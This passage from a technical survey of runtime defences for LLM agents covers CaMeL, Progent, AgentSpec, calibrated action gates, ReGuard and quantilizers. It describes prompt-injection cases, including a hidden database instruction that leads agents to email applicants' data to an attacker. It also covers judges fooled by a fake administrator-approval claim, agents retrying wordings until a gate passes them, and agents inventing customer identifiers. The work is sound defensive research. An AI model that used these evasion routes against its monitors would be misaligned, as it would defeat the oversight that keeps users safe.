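CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent had one agent fetch job applicants' details from a database and another send a summary to a colleague. All three agents used CaMeL without data policies. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the hidden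 instruction as part of the request and emailed the applicants' details to an attacker.

The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts tool calls without separating the models. Its rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An automated solver compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow no additional calls, they take effect immediately; otherwise, someone has to approve them. The researchers prove that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval.

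A language model writes the rules, and this theorem doesn't show that they are right, so their quality has to be tested. In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. The approver in these tests accepted every request. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

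### What narrow interfaces cost in completed tasks

The simplest way to narrow an interface is to remove tools. AgentDojo includes a defence that asks a language model which tools a task needs and removes the others. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested it on banking tasks. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without the defence.

More selective designs can keep more of the agent's usefulness, though results vary widely. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists CaMeL's published results. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports new runs of CaMeL and Progent.

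| Design | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool removal | AgentDojo, banking only | 0.0% | 25.0% | *The Same Zero* |
| CaMeL with o4-mini | AgentDojo, four domains | 1 of 963 | 62.5% to 81.4% by domain | *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* |
| CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro | AgentDojo, four domains | 0 of 963 | 1.4% to 53.8% by domain | *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* |
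| CaMeL, adapted by a competitor | AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | *SecureClaw* |
| Progent, adapted by a competitor | AgentDojo | At least 20 of 629 | 60.8% | *SecureClaw* |
| Lean gate, read-only | DTap, direct attacks | 5.9% | 12.5% | Sankar and colleagues |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack in all of these tests, but the number of tasks it completed depended heavily on the model and the setup. It completed 1.4% of the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with o4-mini. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its data policies on, because the policies made many of the tasks impossible. An agent can recover some of these tasks if a trusted step can declare an untrusted value fit for use, but this measurably weakens security.

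The drop in task completion under the Lean gate came from the permissions, since the same kind of gate had little effect on completion elsewhere. On DTap, a benchmark of simulated attacks, the researchers let the agent read but not change anything, and task completion fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom tasks, which required no changes, were unaffected. In the customer-service tests, where the rules fitted the job, completion fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

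How the gate refuses a call can also affect whether the agent finishes its task. Dantas and colleagues note that blocking most unsafe actions doesn't reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely, since a blocked agent may not know what to do next. When the Lean gate reported which rule a call had broken, four of the five models completed more tasks than when it only refused. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a plan and verify it before any tool runs, so the agent has a permitted route to return to after a refusal. They report 1.7 times the average task success of the best alternatives, with no policy violations.

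Interfaces are hardest to narrow when the agent has to operate ordinary software. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that control a desktop computer. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so its plans have to cover whatever might appear there. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

### Harm through permitted actions

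The Lean gate lets only permitted calls through, so the 5.9% of DTap attacks that succeeded must have used permitted calls or the agent's own text. No proof about an interface rules out such harm. Moon and Varshney exclude deception, manipulation and persuasion from their guarantee because these depend on what a message means. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer one product over other valid choices.

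The office agent could pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. It could also falsely tell the owner that a supplier has changed its name and that the new name should go on the approved list. If the owner agrees, the next payment passes every check and the proof of the cap remains correct.

Narrowing the arguments reduces this risk. If a gate accepts 1,023 different calls, the agent has 1,024 options, including making no call, and its choice can convey at most 10 bits of information. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses a limit of this form, $\log_2(|D|+1)$ bits, which holds however developers trained the model. The limit helps little with the office agent because its `SendMessage` action accepts any text, and a single message could contain the firm's entire customer list.

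The firm could replace free text with a few fixed templates, such as a payment confirmation with an invoice number. The agent then couldn't argue with the owner or leak the customer list in a message, but it also couldn't answer a supplier's question. If the firm wants the agent to answer such questions, a person or another model has to judge what it writes.

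## What a gate on actions can enforce, and what a learned judge costs

A person or model judging the office agent's messages will sometimes be wrong, so a gate that relies on those judgments can't offer the same guarantee as the payment cap. Knowing what a gate can enforce when its information is always correct helps show how these errors weaken it.

Ray examines what a gate can enforce when it acts before an irreversible action. Such a gate records what the agent has done and allows or blocks the action it proposes next. Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that no run it permits breaks the requirement, whatever the agent proposes. A gate that blocks everything would be sound, so Ray also requires the gate to be transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a run that complies.

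### Why a gate can enforce only safety properties

Ray proves that a sound and transparent gate exists exactly when the requirement is a safety property and a program can tell, from any finite record of actions, whether a violation has already occurred. Given such a program, the gate blocks an action only if that action would complete a violation. A blocked action has no outside effect, so blocking can't break the requirement, and the gate blocks nothing in a compliant run.

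Conversely, if a requirement isn't a safety property, some infinite run breaks it even though every finite beginning of that run can be continued into a compliant one. If the agent proposes this run one action at a time, the record and the proposal at each step match those of some compliant run, so a transparent gate must allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole run and isn't sound.

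A gate on actions can't enforce the requirement "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." The gate has to allow the payment, because a confirmation may follow. If none ever comes, the run breaks the requirement, but the gate can't undo the payment.

An older kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can enforce this requirement by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. But a supplier confirms a payment only after receiving it, so the office agent's gate would hold the money forever. The firm could instead forbid any new payment until the supplier has confirmed the last one. This rule is a safety property, and it leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at any time.

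### Requirements that involve counting

A cap on total payments is a safety property, but a gate needs memory to enforce it because the payment that exceeds the cap can be identical to earlier ones.

Ray's example is a daily cap for each recipient. The gate keeps a separate total for each recipient on each date, so a new day starts a new total and no total has to go down. The date must come from a trusted clock.

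Before using a requirement like this, an engineer may want to check that some sequence of actions could break it. If none could, the gate would never block anything, and the engineer probably wrote the requirement incorrectly. A program can do this check for the cap even though the number of recipients is unlimited. It can look at a single recipient, because payments that break one recipient's cap would break it without any payments to the others. If amounts are in whole euros, the program has only 10,002 cases to consider, one for each total from 0 to 10,000 and one for all higher totals, which have the same effect.

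This shortcut requires that counters never decrease and that rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers. Ray proves that the check is then always possible, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the requirement.

The check becomes impossible in general if a requirement uses two counters that go up and down, with rules that depend on whether a counter is zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so an engineer could write a requirement that an agent can break only if a given program eventually stops. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. A gate can still enforce the requirement, since it only has to update the counters and check the next action.

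### Rule-based gates in practice

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for writing rules that a gate applies while an agent runs. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and a response. Their main example asks the user to approve any bank transfer to someone outside the family. A version for the office agent would look like this:

```
rule @check_payee
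trigger Pay
check
    !is_approved_payee
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its choice.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions. It also prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of simulated household tasks and every traffic violation in a set of driving scenarios. The checks took milliseconds.

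Rules that a language model wrote were less complete. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the household rules, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. The rules o1 wrote for code caught 87% of the risky cases, and its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. If the rules don't cover a hazard, the gate allows it every time, so an agent that finds the gap can keep using it.

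VeriGuard, another system from 2025, generates code for its checks and verifies that code, although a verified check can still leave out a hazard.

### Misses and false blocks

A gate can check a payee against a list with a simple lookup. AgentSpec also allows conditions that require a judge, such as whether a message contains sensitive information. In Ray's model, the judge gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (violations the gate allows) but causes more false blocks (harmless actions it stops).

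Ray first tests the theory on an artificial judge. Its scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless actions and 2.5 for violations. These distributions determine how many harmless actions the gate must block to reach a given miss rate.

| Share of violations missed | Share of harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
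| 0.25% | 62% |

The best achievable combinations of the two error rates form a frontier. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other way of using the same score can beat this frontier, so a gate needs more information to improve on it.

One of Ray's experiments shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on knowing where an instruction came from. It uses 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call was instructed by the user and the other by untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. When the prompt included the source, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorized call as riskier in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half, while a model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56%.

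Errors also accumulate over a run. Suppose an agent might attempt a violation at each of 20 steps, and the firm wants at most a 5% chance that any of them succeeds. Dividing the 5% evenly allows a miss rate of 0.25% per step. At that rate, the artificial judge blocks 62% of harmless actions.

### Setting the threshold from known violations

For a real judge, nobody knows the score distributions, so the developer has to set the threshold from examples. Ray uses conformal calibration, which works with any distribution. The developer collects $n$ known violations and records their scores. If the next violation comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. With the threshold at the $k$-th lowest recorded score, the chance that the gate misses the next violation is therefore at most

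$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Even with $k=1$, a miss rate of 0.25% requires at least 399 known violations. With fewer, the method can meet the target only by blocking every action. Calibrating on whole recorded runs avoids dividing the permitted risk among the steps, but those runs must then be representative of future ones.

Ray applied this method to 23 judges, including open models, commercial ones and dedicated safety classifiers. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were the goals of prompt-injection attacks. The chance that a judge scored a random attack goal above a random user task ranged from 66% to 86%, compared with 96% for the artificial judge. Larger models weren't consistently better, and no judge was significantly better than the reference model, Gemma 2 9B, at 81%.

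Only half of the 35 attack goals were available for calibration in each trial. A permitted miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration goals, so at that rate all 23 gates blocked everything. With a permitted rate of 10%, the Gemma gate missed about 1% of attack goals but blocked 78% of ordinary tasks.

The judges saw only the text of each instruction, not the conversation or where the instruction came from. Some of the attack goals look harmless out of context, so a judge that had this context might do considerably better. The study still shows how much a system must give up to get a guarantee when the judge is weak and there are few examples.

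### How blocking changes the agent's proposals

Calibration assumes that violations during use resemble those in the examples. The gate can make this assumption false, because a blocked agent will usually try something else.

Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the judge. After the gate blocks an action, one agent proposes something harmless, while the other sometimes attempts a new violation. The second agent needs a much stricter gate, but you can't tell that from recordings made without one.

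A gate can block fewer harmless proposals at the same risk if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, the agent gets one retry. The retry is a violation 60% of the time if the gate blocked a high-scoring proposal, but only 2% of the time if it blocked a low-scoring one. The judge gives both retries the same score. With the risk held to 5%, a gate that uses the first score as well blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run on average, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

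Ray also ran AgentDojo tasks with a gate in place. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judges were two Qwen models with different thresholds.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

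The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the 560 office-workspace runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26% to 16%. The more lenient gate reduced attacks, but the overall drop was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, Ray compared 389 runs one by one with and without each gate. The stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was in place. The lenient gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes steers the agent into a different attack. Chance may explain part of this, since 45 attacks succeeded in one set of the same 389 runs without a gate and 38 in another.

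### When the agent exploits the judge's errors

An agent that keeps trying after each block is searching for a proposal the judge will accept. If a judge missed 5% of violations and its errors on different wordings were independent, an agent that tried up to 20 wordings would get a violation through 64% of the time. Real errors are correlated, so some violations would never pass and others would pass almost immediately. An agent that learns which wordings work needs fewer attempts.

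Ray tested how easily wording can mislead a judge by adding a 16-token claim of administrator approval to each of the 35 attack goals. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose significantly for 8 of the 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 23% to 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 missed fewer attack goals with the claim, but that difference could be due to chance.

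If rewording can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any threshold, a gate calibrated to a failure rate of $\delta$ over $H$ steps has a true failure rate of at most

$$\delta + H\eta.$$

With an increase of 20 percentage points, this bound exceeds 100% after five steps. A developer who could prove that $\eta$ is small could compensate by calibrating more strictly. That proof requires an upper limit on $\eta$, but testing one suffix gives only a lower limit.

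Exact checks don't have this weakness. No claim of administrator approval in a message changes the total in the payment ledger.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies how often gated agents finish their tasks safely in simulated airline and retail customer service. It covers 2,970 episodes with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some episodes the agent acted directly, while in others the same model also served as a verifier that could reject a proposed action and ask for another.

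In the best-known result, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. The 94% applies to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the retail tasks. Each rejected proposal counts as a separate interception, so an agent rejected three times adds three, even though the experiment's rules then let its last proposal through automatically. This happened in only 28 episodes.

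Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completion to agents finding other unsafe routes after the verifier blocks one, but the rate was just as low without a verifier.

| Model and tasks | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, verifier with the company's rules | Completed in any way, with that verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.5% |
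| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

The verifier therefore didn't cause the problem, and in the GLM airline tasks it seems to have helped a little. The main problem was that the agents invented information. In one retail episode without a verifier, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the lookup succeeded. An audit found invented identifiers in 94% of the GPT-OSS retail episodes. That is hard to reconcile with a 94% interception rate unless the two figures count different violations.

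The verifier's instruction to approve every lookup of a customer's identity may have contributed. The rule exists because the agent needs the lookup to verify the customer, but it also lets an invented name pass. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in earlier tool results. This check is exact and needs no judge, but they haven't tested it.

The evidence that agents can't recover from a block is also weaker than it first appears. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks in episodes without rejections or tool errors, and 18.7% in episodes with rejections only. The paper's 0% recovery rate for safety rejections in GPT-OSS's retail tasks is based on three cases.

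Sah and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the extra computation and conversation that verification adds. Adding the planning and verification steps multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. Dantas and colleagues apply the term to the gap between blocking violations and completing tasks safely. They rate the evidence for it as very uncertain because it comes from one unreplicated study. Larger models may also recover better than the two tested.

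### Gates that let an agent recover

Blocking every unsafe action can also be wrong when the system is already unsafe. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that has to fix a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. The repair takes several actions, and the grid remains unsafe until the last one. A gate that allows only actions leading directly to a safe state blocks the first step of every such repair.

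A gate that allows any action that reduces the total overload can let one line get much worse. For example, an action that changes the overloads on two lines from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but almost doubles one of them. Zhou and colleagues simulate each proposal and allow it only if it overloads no new line and makes no existing overload more than slightly worse. When the gate rejects a proposal, the model can make another, up to three per step, so the choice of gate affects which repair the model finds.

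| Gate allows an action if | Recoveries in three selected scenarios | Recoveries in all 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| It removes every overload | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload rises by no more than 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No line becomes newly overloaded or much worse | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The paper emphasizes the three selected scenarios, where the gate based on the total does much worse than it does overall. The per-line gate recovered in every run of both sets, but it lets an overload grow by up to 5% per step, which could compound to 48% over the eight steps of an episode.

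This gate needs a simulator that correctly predicts the effect of every action. A power-flow calculation can come close, but the office agent has no comparable way to predict the effects of its emails.

### Learning whether a safe continuation remains

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a filter called ReGuard to predict whether the agent can still avoid failure after an action. ReGuard is a learned counterpart of the shield with a backup policy, but it works from text descriptions instead of a table of states.

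The method begins with a margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far state $s$ is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. Let $z$ be the agent's internal summary of the text it has read and the actions it has taken. The safety value of $z$ is

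$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t).$$

The inner minimum is the closest the run comes to failure, and the outer maximum assumes that the agent does its best to avoid failure. If the value is negative, no policy can prevent a failure. Because the value depends only on the worst moment, a large gain can't make up for a crash, as it can in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards.

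The filter learns a value $Q(z,a)$ for each action, using a simulator that reports the true margin. If action $a$ leads to state $s'$ and updated text $z'$, training moves $Q(z,a)$ toward

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Bigr\}.$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes learning converge but gives distant failures less weight. In use, the filter allows a proposed action if its value is positive. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from the recovery policy, which favours high-value actions.

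Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In the driving test, its input was a description of the car's position and surroundings, and its output was a decision to steer left, right or straight ahead. The table compares its recovery policy with others when each controlled the car for the whole drive.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Hit an obstacle or left the road |
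|---|---|---|
| Recovery policy given the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, given text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard then filtered the actions of three other language-model drivers, without being retrained for each one. It gave all three a higher success rate than a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. That monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it predicted a crash. A real car can't avoid an obstacle by refusing to choose an action. Adding a good recovery policy to the monitor hardly helped, because its warnings came too late for the car to turn away.

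In the shopping test, the agent had to get the cart under $50 by removing up to five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and the untrained 1-billion-parameter model succeeded with five. A short program that removed the most expensive item each time would succeed whenever success is possible, so this task didn't need a learned filter.

ReGuard also gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% when ReGuard stepped in whenever it predicted danger. When the simulated driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. In both cases the researchers told ReGuard which way to steer, so this test measured only how well it persuaded the driver.

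### What is lost when the safe set is learned

A learned filter replaces the proof behind an exact shield with an estimate of safety. If that estimate is too high for one action, the filter may let the agent enter a state it can't recover from.

ReGuard often makes this error. When its own recovery policy would fail after a proposed action, it classified the action as unsafe only 56% of the time, though it approved 99% of safe actions. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the filter overestimates its ability to recover. An overall accuracy score can hide this weakness if most of the test cases are safe.

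Search makes such errors worse in two ways. The recovery policy favours actions with high estimated values, so the optimizer's curse applies to the filter's choices. The agent can also search among the actions the filter allows, and the filter may have allowed some of the highest-scoring ones only because it overrated them. None of the drivers in these tests had been trained to get past ReGuard, so the results don't show how well it would work against an agent that had.

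Testing a learned filter with a particular agent can show only that failures are rare, and that result no longer applies if either the filter or the agent changes. ReGuard also learns a single definition of failure, so a new safety requirement requires retraining it in a simulator that can measure the margin for that requirement.

The office agent's firm can limit the damage by placing the payment tool's exact checks after the learned filter. Every payment then has to pass those checks, including any the recovery policy proposes. A mistake by the filter could still let a harmful message through, but it couldn't cause a payment above the cap.

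## Limiting how far search moves from a trusted policy

No exact check covers messages, but the firm may already have a policy it trusts to write them, such as an older version of the agent with a long, clean record. It can let a new version search for better messages while limiting how much more likely any message becomes than under the trusted policy. By the likelihood-ratio bound, if no message becomes more than $M$ times as likely, the failure rate is at most $M$ times that of the trusted policy.

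### Choosing at random from the top 1%

A quantilizer builds this limit into the way it chooses. It ranks the base policy's actions by score, keeps those that make up the top fraction $q$ of the base policy's choices, and picks one of them at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. If no two actions tie at the cutoff, the quantilizer's policy is

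$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times as high. If the older version of the office agent sends a harmful message once in a million times and $q$ is 1%, the new version does so at most once in ten thousand. The rate reaches that limit only if every harmful message scores in the top 1%. The bound holds even if the scorer is bad, though a bad scorer makes the agent less useful.

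Among policies that satisfy this bound for every possible kind of harm, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. If a policy made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as $\pi_0$ does, a harm caused by that action alone would break the bound. Each action's probability can therefore be at most $\pi_0(a)/q$. The quantilizer maximizes expected score within these limits by giving actions their maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to one.

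Best-of-100 selection has the same limit of 100 but uses it less effectively, because 37% of its choices fall outside the base policy's top 1%. Drawing 10,000 candidates and picking at random from the best 100 approximates a quantilizer more closely. The limit is still $10{,}000/100 = 100$, but the agent has to score 100 times as many candidates. A contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

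*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes quantilization as a compromise between imitating demonstrations and optimizing a proxy, a goal that only roughly matches what the designer wants. The imitation is only as good as the base policy, and MIRI lists the choice of that policy as a weakness. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions carry high stakes. Suppose the clerk's habit of paying some invoices early costs the firm 50 euros a day in interest and earns 60 euros' worth of goodwill. If the agent's score counts neither, a 1% quantilizer could raise the cost to 5,000 euros a day without increasing the goodwill.

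Another worry is that a cautious agent might do its job by building a second agent that maximizes. A quantilizer would rarely do this, provided the base policy almost never builds such agents.

### Twenty steps or one plan

The limit applies to a single choice. If the agent chooses this way at every step, the factors multiply, as they do for best-of-$N$ selection.

A small game shows how selecting on each turn, rather than over whole games, adds risk. An agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, one after the other, and its score is their sum. The base policy picks both uniformly at random. A pair is harmful only if both numbers exceed 0.875, so the base policy names a harmful pair in one game out of 64 on average. An agent that chooses from the top 12.5% of numbers on each turn names a harmful pair in every game, which is 64 times the base policy's risk. An agent that chooses from the top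 12.5% of pairs, those with a sum of at least 1.5, does so in one game out of eight, which is 8 times the base policy's risk.

Choosing whole plans therefore restores the $1/q$ bound for the entire run, but the agent needs a world model to score the plans, since it can't try 10,000 of them in the real world and keep the best. The agent also can't respond to a supplier's reply unless its plan already specifies what to do about that reply.

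A developer who prefers step-by-step choices can keep the factor for the whole run at 100 by making each step much less selective. Over 20 steps, each step may multiply probabilities by at most $100^{1/20} \approx 1.26$, so the agent can reject only the worst 21% of actions at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it can reject only the worst 0.5% at each step.

If the harm at each step depends only on that step's action and the harms add up, the factors don't multiply across steps, so choosing from the top 10% at every step causes at most 10 times the base policy's total harm, however long the run is. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this idea to tasks with changing states by replacing the unknown harm of a whole run with an unknown penalty in the reward. It shows that the best policy of this kind can choose actions from the current state alone, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for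 finding it.

It is risky to assume that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy decides by tossing a coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, yet the agent could write any program of that length. The office agent's payment cap is a more ordinary example, since individually harmless payments can together exceed it.

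### Setting the limit from the trusted policy's record

The factor $1/q$ applies to the worst case for where the harmful actions rank. Records of the trusted policy can show how much of that caution is necessary. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to choose the limit. The method needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose failure rate is within the developer's tolerance $\alpha$, an optimized policy $\pi$, and a log of the safe policy's actions that shows which ones caused a violation.

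The obvious approach is to estimate the risk of many compromises between the two policies and deploy the boldest one that looks safe. This invites the optimizer's curse, because the boldest candidate to pass is often one whose risk the data understate. The method guards against this in four steps:

1. Choose a limit $\beta$, cap the probability of each action at $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In symbols, $\pi^{(\beta)}(a) \propto \min(\pi(a),\, \beta\,\pi_0(a))$.
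2. Give each action $a_i$ in the log a weight $w_i = \pi^{(\beta)}(a_i)/\pi_0(a_i)$, so that actions the capped policy would take more often count for more.
3. Estimate the risk from the weighted log, after adding an imaginary violation with the largest weight any action could have.
4. Start with a very small $\beta$ and raise it until the estimate exceeds $\alpha$. Use the last value that passed.

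If $\ell_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the adjusted estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat R(\beta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i + w_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}}.$$

Suppose the office agent can reply to a payment reminder by acknowledging it, asking for details, or promising to pay. The safe policy chooses these replies 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the time, and the optimized policy chooses them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The log contains 3,000 replies by the safe policy, including three promises to pay, one of which was for a debt the firm didn't owe.

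| Limit $\beta$ | Acknowledges | Asks for details | Promises to pay | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as the safe policy) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 24% | 73% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 (same as the optimized policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 33% |

With a tolerance of 2%, the developer would stop at $\beta = 10$. Promises are then 24 times as likely as under the safe policy, which exceeds the cap of 10 because rescaling raises every probability after the cap is applied. If a third of all promises are harmful, the true failure rate is 0.8%. The estimate is twice that because of the imaginary violation.

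The order in which settings are tested matters because risk doesn't always rise with $\beta$. When the harmful actions ranked just below the top 1%, best-of-1,000 was safer than best-of-100. Testing from the boldest setting down and stopping at the first pass could select a setting that passed by luck. Testing from the most cautious setting up ensures that every more cautious setting has passed too.

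To act under the capped policy, the agent can draw a reply from the optimized policy and accept it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0(a)/\pi(a))$, drawing again after each rejection. In this example, it would accept 41% of the replies it draws at $\beta = 10$. The firm can change its tolerance without retraining either policy. The firm needs the probability that each policy assigns to a complete reply, which a developer can compute for a language model it runs itself.

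### What the theorem promises

Let $L$ be the loss from the next action and $B$ the largest loss possible, which is 1 for a yes-or-no violation. Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon.$$

The stability term $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ depends on any single record. It bounds the average relative change in $\beta$ when the calibration leaves out one record instead of another. With the cap, a 1% change in $\beta$ changes each action's probability by at most about 1%, so the policy is stable when $\beta$ is.

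With a tolerance of 2%, an $\epsilon$ of 1% gives a bound of 3.0%, and an $\epsilon$ of 10% gives 11.8%. In the log of payment reminders, leaving out the only violation would roughly double the permitted $\beta$, so $\epsilon$ would be about 1 and the bound would exceed 100%. In a log with hundreds of violations, leaving out any one of them would change $\beta$ little. The method therefore seems better suited to cases where the tolerance is several percent and the safe policy fails often enough to provide data than to cases where nobody has yet seen the failure.

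The bound is also an average over the situations the agent meets and over the logs the developer might have collected. The average can be 2% if half of all possible logs produce a policy that fails 4% of the time and the other half produce one that never fails. The failures can also fall mostly on one kind of customer. Prinster and colleagues say this kind of guarantee suits the decision to deploy a policy across a population, but is less informative about a particular action in a particular case.

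### Medical answers, data selection and sequence design

Prinster and colleagues report three experiments. The first tests only the calibration step, with no policy to control. GPT-3.5 had answered medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. A filter then removed claims with low confidence scores, and the calibration set the cutoff to keep the share of false claims among the remaining ones within a target. The calibration met every target over 25 random splits of the data and kept at least as many of the true claims as the alternatives did.

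In the second experiment, a learner repeatedly chose which records to add to its training data from datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. It preferred records it was uncertain about, and the researchers had defined a constraint that such records tended to violate. The full method kept violations at the 20% target while the learner's predictions improved. On some datasets, the controlled learner was more accurate in the end than the uncontrolled one.

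The third experiment most closely resembles a searching agent. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens for a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. The researchers repeatedly retrained it towards sequences that scored well. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for valid sequences. The method kept this share near whatever level the researchers chose. Levels above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations.

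An infeasible sequence wastes one evaluation. These results show that the method can hold a violation rate at a chosen level while training pushes it up, but the levels are far higher than anyone would accept for fraudulent payments.

### When each update changes the next round's data

A developer who updates the agent repeatedly faces feedback covariate shift. The developer uses the first log to choose a new policy, collects a second log with that policy, and uses both logs to choose a third. Because each new policy depends on the earlier data, the records aren't independent draws from fixed policies, and the simple weights from step 2 may no longer be valid.

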